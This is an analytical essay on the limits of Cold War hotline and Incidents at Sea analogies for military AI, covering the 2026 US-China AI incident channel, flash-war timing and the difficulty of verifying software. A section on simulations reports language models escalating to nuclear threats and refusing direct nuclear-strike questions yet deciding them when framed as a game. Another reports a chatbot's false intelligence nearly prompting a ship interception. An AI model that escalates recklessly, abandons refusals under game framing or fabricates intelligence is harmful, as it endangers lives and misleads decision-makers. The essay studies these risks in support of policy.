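# Limits of Cold War hotline and incidents-at-sea analogies for military AI

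## What the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did, and how they are being copied for AI

The Washington-Moscow hotline and the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) are Cold War arrangements for avoiding a war that neither superpower wanted. The hotline, which opened in 1963, is a standing direct link between the two governments for use in a crisis. INCSEA, which the two navies signed in 1972, set rules for warships and military aircraft operating close to each other. Researchers and officials now treat both as models for agreements on military AI, which ranges from software for sorting early-warning data to autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"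 dialogue amid AI tensions* that some had already likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

All these arrangements address the danger of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows without either government choosing to escalate it. Military AI could add to this danger. A drone may follow its programming where a human officer would have held back. The other side may be unable to tell whether a shot was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Machines may also fight one another faster than people can intervene, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a flash war.

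### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Both Cold War arrangements are confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps in which rivals share information or follow set rules of conduct so that neither misreads the other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) uses Marie-France Desjardins's list of four kinds. Governments can share information, let in inspectors and observers, agree on "rules of the road" for military operations, or limit the readiness and movements of their forces. The hotline is an information-sharing measure, and INCSEA is mostly a set of rules of the road.

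Arms control goes further, because states agree not to develop, field or use a weapon, or to give up some feature or use of it. INCSEA and the hotline removed no ships or missiles. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, nevertheless calls the hotline memorandum the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two powers. The distinction is still worth keeping because cheating has different consequences in each case. A government that scraps a weapon is exposed if its rival secretly keeps one, so it will want verification, a means of checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. Installing a telegraph line requires giving up very little, so governments can easily agree to one and just as easily ignore it.

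Countries were using confidence-building measures before diplomats made the term a formal concept in 1975, at the Helsinki conference on European security. Other rivals then adopted such measures, with mixed results. On the border between India and China, they did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides' troops generally avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

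### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had no quick way to talk. Messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels and sometimes arrived many hours late. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that the embassy handed its cables to a Western Union messenger, and the diplomats could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). At one point, Miller recounts, President Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Premier Khrushchev, and his advisers were guessing at what the Soviets meant.

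On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the disarmament committee in Geneva, proposing a direct emergency link among other measures. The paper focused less on aggression than on the risk that, in a crisis, one side could mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and respond rapidly and out of proportion. The Soviet Union agreed to the link on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, and the link went into service on 30 August. Strategists of the time also thought that if war broke out, leaders would need the link to keep the war limited and later to end it.

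The original hotline was a pair of teletype terminals, which print text sent over a wire, rather than a red telephone. The later upgrades to fax (in place by 1986) and email (2008) still carried writing. Text leaves a record, avoids a conversation through interpreters, and lets leaders take advice before answering. It is slow compared with software, but that was not a concern in 1963.

The hotline had been running for eight years before the two sides specified some of the circumstances in which they would use it. They did so in 1971, in an accompanying agreement on nuclear accidents. That agreement also called on each side to notify the other of military activities, such as missile launches, that might be misunderstood.

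The hotline's best-documented use was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. Neither government used it in the tense weeks beforehand. Once the fighting began, they exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Johnson used them to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted to restrain Israel and end the war. Kosygin repeatedly found that Johnson's assurances did not match what Israeli forces were doing. On 10 June he complained that the American information about a halt in Syria was "not borne out". He then threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash between the two powers and a "grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because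 Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

Miller concludes that the hotline is only a conduit, and that the messages it carries can calm or inflame a crisis. Later cases support this. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used the hotline to keep up the pressure on Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971, and Jimmy Carter claimed that he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A Harvard group also warned in 1983 that the physical link might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange.

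Ruhl, who favours hotlines, concedes that it is hard to judge how much good the hotline did, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the link. It is safe to say only that the hotline gave two leaders who wanted to avoid war a fast and authoritative way to tell each other so, if they chose to use it.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

INCSEA dealt with confrontations between naval crews, several ranks below the heads of government who used the hotline. Through the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other across the oceans. Ships cut across one another's bows, crews trained guns on the other side's vessels, and aircraft flew mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian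 Sea after a low pass near the American aircraft carrier *Essex*. A captain who sees a missile launcher swing towards his ship cannot know whether it is a drill, and he may have very little time to decide how to respond.

The two navies signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972, at the summit that also produced the first treaty limits on strategic nuclear weapons. Its core is a handful of rules that any watch officer could follow:

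- Ships keep well clear of each other to avoid collision, and a ship that is shadowing another stays at a distance that does not endanger it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots do not fly mock attacks.
- Ships manoeuvring close together use agreed international signals, including one to warn that submarines are exercising nearby.
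- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of activity at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement also let the two navies handle complaints themselves. They passed complaints to each other through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations of officers met once a year to review the cases. Because naval officers judged the incidents as questions of seamanship, a near miss did not have to become a diplomatic protest. None of this required inspecting ships or disclosing how their weapons worked.

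INCSEA has a high reputation, but Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper is careful to call its success "perceived". That caution is warranted, because a fall in incidents after 1972 would not show that the rules caused it. Relations between Washington and Moscow were warming at the time, so crews may have had fewer orders to harass. The collisions had also frightened both navies, which gave each its own reasons to restrain its captains. Incident counts also depend on what captains report, which a new reporting system is bound to change. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on safe conduct in air and sea encounters in 2014, yet their ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents, which suggests that a written agreement alone is not enough to prevent them.

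### What both arrangements relied on

Four main conditions allowed the rules and the telegraph line to do some good between these two rivals, and the negotiators had little need to write those conditions down.

Under both the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, people in command had time to decide. In 1967 Johnson could read a threat from Kosygin, discuss it with his advisers and choose a reply. Officers at sea had minutes or less, but they could still read a signal flag and change course.

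The conduct the agreement covered was also visible. If a destroyer cut across another ship's bow, the other crew could photograph it and bring the pictures to the yearly meeting. The Soviet navy could establish that an American captain had come too close without knowing what he was thinking or what orders he had.

Each government controlled its own forces. If the Soviet delegation promised that its pilots would stop flying mock attacks, the Soviet government could enforce that promise by disciplining them. In the 1967 hotline messages, by contrast, Johnson gave Kosygin assurances about Syria that depended on Israel, which Johnson did not control. The assurances turned out wrong, and Kosygin could not tell whether Johnson was badly informed or lying.

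The last condition is a shared wish to avoid an accidental war. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments accepted that war might come but, as CNAS puts it, wanted it to come only by deliberate decision. Though still adversaries, each therefore gained when the other understood it correctly, at least about whether an attack was under way.

### A rulebook for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper applies INCSEA to AI most directly. They propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with rules for ships, aircraft and vehicles that act without a human operator. They reason that a human officer can work with an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system carries out its programming even when the situation makes that foolish. If its communications are down, nobody can call it back. The other side has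 to guess whether any human intended what the machine did.

Much of the plan has a counterpart in INCSEA. It would set rules of the road for encounters, mainly in the air and at sea. Governments would share information about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas, much as the two navies gave notice of dangerous activity. Officers would consult each other when questions arose. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that the plan could include a hotline for responding to incidents as they happen, which would combine the two Cold War models in one agreement. The agreement would not need to be legally binding or as formal as INCSEA, but governments would have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

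They also draw on an older precedent, prize law, which European states developed from the Middle Ages to the nineteenth century. It governed which vessels warships and licensed privateers could attack, how they had to mark themselves and how they had to treat a captured crew. In one respect it fits better than INCSEA, because those captains spent long periods out of their governments' reach, much like a drone without a radio link.

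On this account, the best rules enforce themselves because breaking them hurts the breaker. An army that kills prisoners teaches its enemy never to surrender. The equivalent for drones might be a public declaration that an autonomous ship will fire back if fired on but will never fire first. If every navy followed that rule, no machine would start the shooting. A government could announce the rule alone, without a treaty, much as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right and advise others to do the same.

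Some of INCSEA's rules look easy to translate into software. A minimum distance is a number, and a program may well follow it more reliably than a bored or angry captain. Other rules require judgment. INCSEA required aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution and prudence in approaching the other side's ships, and it is far from obvious how to program that.

Signals are harder still. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how much they do on their own. A fighter pilot who tips a wing shows real missiles, but a light shows only the level of autonomy its owner wishes to display, and the owner may have reasons to deceive. Even honest markings could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own equipment. Another idea is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but governments do not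 like to withdraw forces from waters they claim, which is where this would help most.

The strongest objection comes from the First World War. Prize law required a submarine to surface before acting against a merchant ship, which made the submarine easy to sink. The rules stayed the same, submarine crews stopped obeying them, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. If rules for drones take away a navy's advantage in the same way, it will probably drop them too. Horowitz and Scharre accept this, and offer their measures as preliminary ideas to examine, without advocating any of them. The idea still has some support in both the United States and China. Ruhl reports that the US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement of this kind, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, pointed to INCSEA as a model for managing rivalry with the United States.

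### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The other proposal is modeled on the hotline. Ruhl argued for it in 2024, weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risk. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington needs to tell Beijing that the drone's actions are unintended. He thought the two governments could open a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines, a leaders' hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. He also wanted an AI version of the 1971 accidents agreement, with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

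In September 2026, China and the United States discussed AI around their trade consultations just before the summit in Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Beijing had not yet answered at the time of that report, but it agreed within a week.

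The two governments published nearly the same text, with a few small differences. In the White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. In the Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "SI", but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in terms probably doesn't matter as long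 as both mean AI in general. If American officials came to use "SI" only for the most advanced models, the two governments would have agreed to report different things.

Neither text mentions military systems in its sentence on the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that Bessent described it as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. That description seems to fit a company's AI system breaking into a computer network better than a drone opening fire. It is unclear whether Ruhl's stray drone would qualify.

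Separately, the two militaries plan to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The item does not mention AI and sets no date. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), attributed the memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, which it called light on details. The plan probably goes back to November 2025, when, as The Watch reported, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and the Chinese defence minister agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. The arrangement that names AI leaves out the armed forces, so neither one expressly covers military AI. Someone worried about autonomous weapons would want the two joined, or at least a clear rule about which line to use.

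The AI incidents channel lacks defined rules and procedures that it would need to work. On 17 November EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The early hotline survived similar gaps, but its users were two leaders who would recognise a nuclear crisis, and an AI incident is much harder to recognise. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend starting with regular meetings in a standing forum that draws on the 1998 maritime consultations. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some use in them.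 The forum would resemble INCSEA's yearly review and give officials somewhere to work out what an incident is.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described the channel as "proposed". Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions neither a session of the AI Dialogue nor a working channel. Officials may have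 met without the leaders' readout mentioning it, so the omission does not show that the November exchange fell through. As of that date, though, both the exchange and the channel were unconfirmed. The 1963 hotline went into service ten weeks after its signing, but its engineers had a signed memorandum to work from.

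## Whether there is time to call

A hotline can help only if the danger lasts longer than the call. Paul Scharre argues that fighting between automated systems could be over, or out of control, before a call could help. His main evidence is an accident on the stock market.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. In a joint report that September, summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission named one large sale as the main trigger. At 2.32 pm, on a day when buyers were already scarce, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1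 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the same fund had once spread a sale of that size over five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Between 2.41 and 2.44 the price fell about 3 per cent. Then, within about fifteen seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

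At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. CME Group, which owns the exchange, wrote in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that the safeguard arguably "worked very well". The regulators agreed that a pause can give people time to think and programs time to reset. But some individual shares kept falling, a few of them to one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

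*The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day much as they had on the three days before. If anything, this makes the military comparison more worrying, because the crash did not require any program to malfunction.

The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, did not operate that day because prices had not fallen far enough. Regulators then added five-minute halts for single shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm.

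Two years after the flash crash, one firm's faulty program did great damage on its own. In 2012, a botched update at Knight Capital activated a defective, unused function that the firm had left in the software that sent its orders to market. The SEC (2013) found in *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* that the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its own system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error, but nobody acted on them. Forty-five minutes is enough time for a phone call, but a call does little good when the people involved don't yet know what has gone wrong.

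### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre applies this to war, where reacting faster is an advantage, so each military is under pressure to automate if its rivals do. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Militaries also keep their software secret from each other, as trading firms do. Neither side can therefore test how its systems will interact with the other's, and the first real test may come in a crisis. If the systems then react to each other in an unforeseen way, they may do so faster than anyone can follow.

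In a market, the exchange can halt all trading at that point. In war, as Scharre put it in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), "there is no referee to call time-out". Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) makes the same comparison. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price.

A small part of this is already in service. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried defences that can shoot down incoming missiles without further orders once the crew switches on the automatic mode. At least thirty countries have such systems, though they have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. Scharre worries that the same arrangement could spread, over several decades, to swarms of thousands of drones along a whole front.

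### How long a call takes

Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol boat, and Washington wants to tell Beijing that the drone malfunctioned and ask it to hold fire. The times below are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem. The first column is for a clear event and a well-rehearsed staff, and the second is for a confusing event at an inconvenient hour.

| Step | Quick call (assumed minutes) | Slow call (assumed minutes) |
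|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | 1 | 10 |
| Establish the facts | 10 | 120 |
| Draft and approve a message | 5 | 30 |
| Send it | 1 | 2 |
| Translate it | 3 | 15 |
| Decide how to respond | 10 | 60 |
| Order a halt and reach the forces | 5 | 30 |
| **Total** | **35** | **267** |

The quick call takes 35 minutes and the slow one almost four and a half hours. Establishing the facts accounts for almost half of the difference, more than any other step. Past accidents suggest that the range assumed for this step is reasonable. Scharre's CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find another that had stuck open. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control took 17 minutes to work out why their instruments were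 giving strange readings. In both accidents, people were examining their own equipment and no enemy was trying to mislead them.

A better telephone line would hardly help. With instant transmission and instant translation, the quick call would still take 31 minutes.

The durations of these events are also assumed. Two automated defences that fire on each other might finish in ten seconds, when the quick call has barely begun. A cyber operation might spread through a network and do its damage in twenty minutes, too soon for a call to prevent it, though a call might prevent a second round. A naval confrontation that builds over six hours leaves time even for the slow call. The Cold War models come from this last kind of case, and in June 1967 leaders used the hotline during a crisis that lasted for days.

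The last step in the table may also fail altogether. If jamming has cut a drone's radio link, its government can agree to a halt but cannot send the order to the drone.

### Where the market comparison is weak

Orders to sell shares arrive almost at once, but ships, drones and missiles have to travel. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres. That is too short for the quick call, but it gives a commander on the spot some chance to react. Scharre said at the Carnegie Council that a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because the limits of physics would slow it enough for people to begin to react. He thought cyberspace was entirely different, since programs there can interact in milliseconds. A flash war therefore seems likely mainly where human decisions are the slowest step, as in cyber operations or between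 armed machines a few hundred metres apart.

A fast weapon also doesn't require a fast decision to go to war. A ship may have seconds to shoot down a missile, but its captain can take longer to decide whether to fire back, and the government can take days to decide what to do next. The flash crash spread because many programs were trading on the same prices, but two drones that shoot at each other in the South China Sea will not set off missile batteries a thousand kilometres away unless someone has connected the drones to the batteries.

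Scharre says that militaries have choices about how they use automation, and that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control. Competition may weaken that preference, but governments can resist the pressure, especially over decisions to widen a war.

A good reply is that a fast exchange could set off a slower crisis. For example, one side's automated cyber defence might strike back at an intruder and, within seconds, disable part of a network that the other side uses to watch for missiles. No one would have been hurt, but the officers who had lost their screens would have to decide whether an attack was coming. Traders faced a similar problem in 2010, when some firms' systems shut down automatically and their staff had to judge whether the prices were real. Some feared a cataclysm they had not yet heard about.

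I think this reply is the most plausible version of the flash war danger, and the one in which a call might help. The cyber exchange is over before anyone picks up the phone, but the crisis that follows may last for hours.

### What simulations show about escalation

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude, in the place of leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose actions from a numbered scale, on which tactical nuclear use began at 450 and 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. All the models made nuclear threats, but fewer went on to tactical use, and strategic war was rare. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents randomly raised its choices of 725 and 950. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

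Earlier models did no better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models played eight nations over two simulated weeks, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first in every scenario, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation.

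These results may not carry over to real advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but that all nine would make that decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game.

None of this is evidence about speed. The experiments record which step a model picks, and it could pick the same step after a week's delay. They are a reason to keep language models away from decisions about escalation, however much time there is. The accident rule is most relevant to a hotline, because a leader whose forces had gone further than ordered would badly want to tell the other side.

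### The Chinese ship

The best-documented recent scare involved a chatbot, not an autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, two days before Bessent proposed the AI incidents channel to Chinese officials. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

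According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. The military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board.

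According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report only just before the planned operation, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Its account relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond when Schuler's source asked for comment. In the judgment of one of the four, the report "almost started a war". China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest, but the chatbot's error still created a serious risk.

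Lack of time was not the main problem. People wrote the report, passed it on, read it and prepared aircraft, which probably took hours at least. At any point someone could have asked where the claim about the cargo came from.

INCSEA-style rules would not have helped much. They cover how crews manoeuvre safely near each other, and a boarding party that follows them can still be ordered onto the wrong ship. A call to Beijing might have helped, but Washington had little apparent reason to make one. American officials who believed the report would have expected China to deny it, and would have worried that a call would give China warning. They also could not have reported an AI incident, because they did not know there had been one. Once they knew, they could cancel the operation without calling. A call would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead, to explain the mistake before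 China decided how to respond.

A check of the underlying intelligence did work, but it came very late. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information produced with AI. A rule requiring someone to trace such a claim to its source before forces move would have addressed this case directly, and the United States could adopt it without China's agreement.

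### Measures that act before a call

If a call may come too late, the protection has to be in place beforehand. The most familiar proposal is to require a person to approve each attack. The United States and China have already agreed to something similar for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep those weapons under human control.

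Human approval adds little protection if the person merely accepts what the machine reports. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The battery needed human approval to fire, and the operator gave it, killing both of the Tornado's crew. An army investigation criticised the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

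In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators told him they could see nothing, and he correctly reported a malfunction. He had only minutes, but he also had information from outside the system. In Scharre's account, the hotline played no part, although it had been open for twenty years.

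Limits on area and duration do not depend on anyone's judgment in the moment or on a working radio. Scharre contrasts homing missiles, which have little freedom once launched, with the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can search for radars over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours. A drone that must stay within ten kilometres of its ship and shut down after twenty minutes can still make a terrible mistake, but it can't spread the fighting very far. Keeping the two sides' machines apart also helps because it allows more time to respond. An armed boat moving at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cross ten kilometres, but only seconds to cross a hundred metres.

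The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points to the stock market's circuit breakers as a promising model for military AI. A military version might make a weapon cease fire after a set number of shots, or whenever it loses contact with its commanders, until a person restarts it. But an exchange stops every trader at the same moment, while each military can stop only its own weapons. Both sides are safer if both stop, but if only one does, its ships are defenceless against an enemy that is still shooting.

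A rival could also exploit a stop that it knew about. Scharre lists exploitation of predictable behaviour among the ways military systems fail, and an enemy who knew that a ship's guns would pause after ten shots could send ten cheap decoys first. Each navy would therefore want to keep its thresholds secret, but the other side would have to know them to rely on them. Even if a navy published a threshold, it could change the software setting overnight without visibly altering the ship.

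## Whether anyone can check what the software did

A government would want to know before an incident whether the other side was keeping its promises about how its machines work, and afterward whether the machine involved did what its commanders intended. Both questions concern software, which outsiders can rarely examine and may not understand even if they do.

### Why software is hard to inspect

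Suppose two navies agree that their armed drone boats will fire only after a person approves. An inspector who boards one will find the same hull, gun and radar whether or not the boat needs approval to fire, because the difference may be a single setting. The owner could change that setting by radio as soon as the inspector leaves.

Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that is computed from the whole file and changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching fingerprint at the next visit would show that the file was the same. But the inspectors would be relying on the boat's own computer for a true copy of the program it actually runs. The navy would also have honest reasons to update the program every few weeks, and each update would require another visit.

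Few navies would let a rival read the boat's program. The code would reveal what the boat's sensors miss and when the boat holds its fire, which is what an enemy would need to know to get close and sink it.

Reading the code might not help much either. A system that has learned from examples stores what it learned as a mass of numbers, and none of them is a readable rule for when the boat will fire. The remaining option is testing, but there can be too many situations to test. If ten conditions could affect a drone boat, such as wave height or the number of fishing boats nearby, and each had ten possible values, there would be ten billion combinations. Testing one per second would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish in about four months, but they would cover only the ten conditions that someone had thought of. CNAS warns that learned systems can do well in the laboratory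 and then fail badly when their surroundings change. Militaries also have little data on the rare events that matter most, such as a nuclear attack.

Inspecting missiles was easier than checking what AI software did. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that any trained expert could check such a measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to break neural networks down into parts that people can understand, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

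### Why dual-use technology makes agreements harder

AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but so is almost every other technology, including many that governments have managed to limit. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the prospects for an arms control agreement depend on two more specific properties.

Whether anyone can check compliance depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. That in turn depends on what the technology looks like, how countries make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, a rival can cheat openly, and only close inspection will catch it.

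The other property is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine something with many uses learn about much more than the agreement covers. A visit to a civilian drone factory, for instance, might reveal trade secrets as well as how many military drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies and found roughly this pattern:

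| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: agreements, with several ways to verify them | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements, with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

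Nuclear inspections were acceptable because they revealed little about a country's other forces. A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have needed inspections because many ordinary spacecraft could double as weapons, but those inspections could have exposed secrets about other American satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures could create "an unacceptable risk". Several rounds of talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where a ban needs inspections that could reveal too much, and they expect military AI to fall into it.

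The theory deliberately sets aside other causes, such as the balance of power. The dead zone also contains only a few technologies, most of them recent, so great-power rivalry may account for some of the failures. Still, the reasoning fits AI well. A navigation program for a survey boat may differ little from one for an armed boat, and the same methods are used in radar, logistics and commercial products. Governments may find it easier to limit a narrow use of AI than military AI as a whole, just as the nuclear treaties limited bombs but not power stations.

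### Rules about conduct

Neither the hotline nor INCSEA involved any inspections. INCSEA did without them because it regulated conduct that crews could see, and an autonomous incidents agreement could do the same. CNAS argues that other countries could watch how a drone behaves even though its code is hidden, and could judge whether it was following the rules, depending on how negotiators had written them. They could check whether a drone stayed 500 metres away, but not whether a person was in control of it. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest managing behaviour where limits on the technology are impossible to verify, but concede that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

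Suppose the United States and China agree that no uncrewed vessel may come within 500 metres of the other side's warships or point a weapon at them. An uncrewed Chinese patrol boat two kilometres from an American destroyer turns towards it at 30 knots and crosses the 500-metre line about 97 seconds later. The boat does not answer the radio, and it stops 300 metres away with its gun pointing at the destroyer's bridge.

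| What the destroyer's crew can record | What they cannot tell from it |
|---|---|
| Distance: the boat came within 300 metres | Whether an officer, the program or an intruder chose the approach |
| Course: it headed straight for the destroyer | Whether its own sensors told it that a warship was there |
| Signals: it did not reply, and its lights indicated remote control | Whether it received the call, and whether the lights were truthful |
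| Weapon direction: the gun pointed at the bridge | Whether a person must approve before it fires |

The crew's records are enough to prove that the boat broke the rules, but they do not show why. An officer may have ordered the approach, or the program may have followed its instructions in a situation its designers had not foreseen. A sensor may have failed, or someone else may have fed the boat a false position or taken control of it. The destroyer's radar would show the same track in each case.

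CNAS notes that this doubt is not new, because a human captain can also exceed his orders. But a navy can question a captain, and his rivals can at least assume that somebody intended what the ship did. An uncrewed boat may approach without anyone having intended it.

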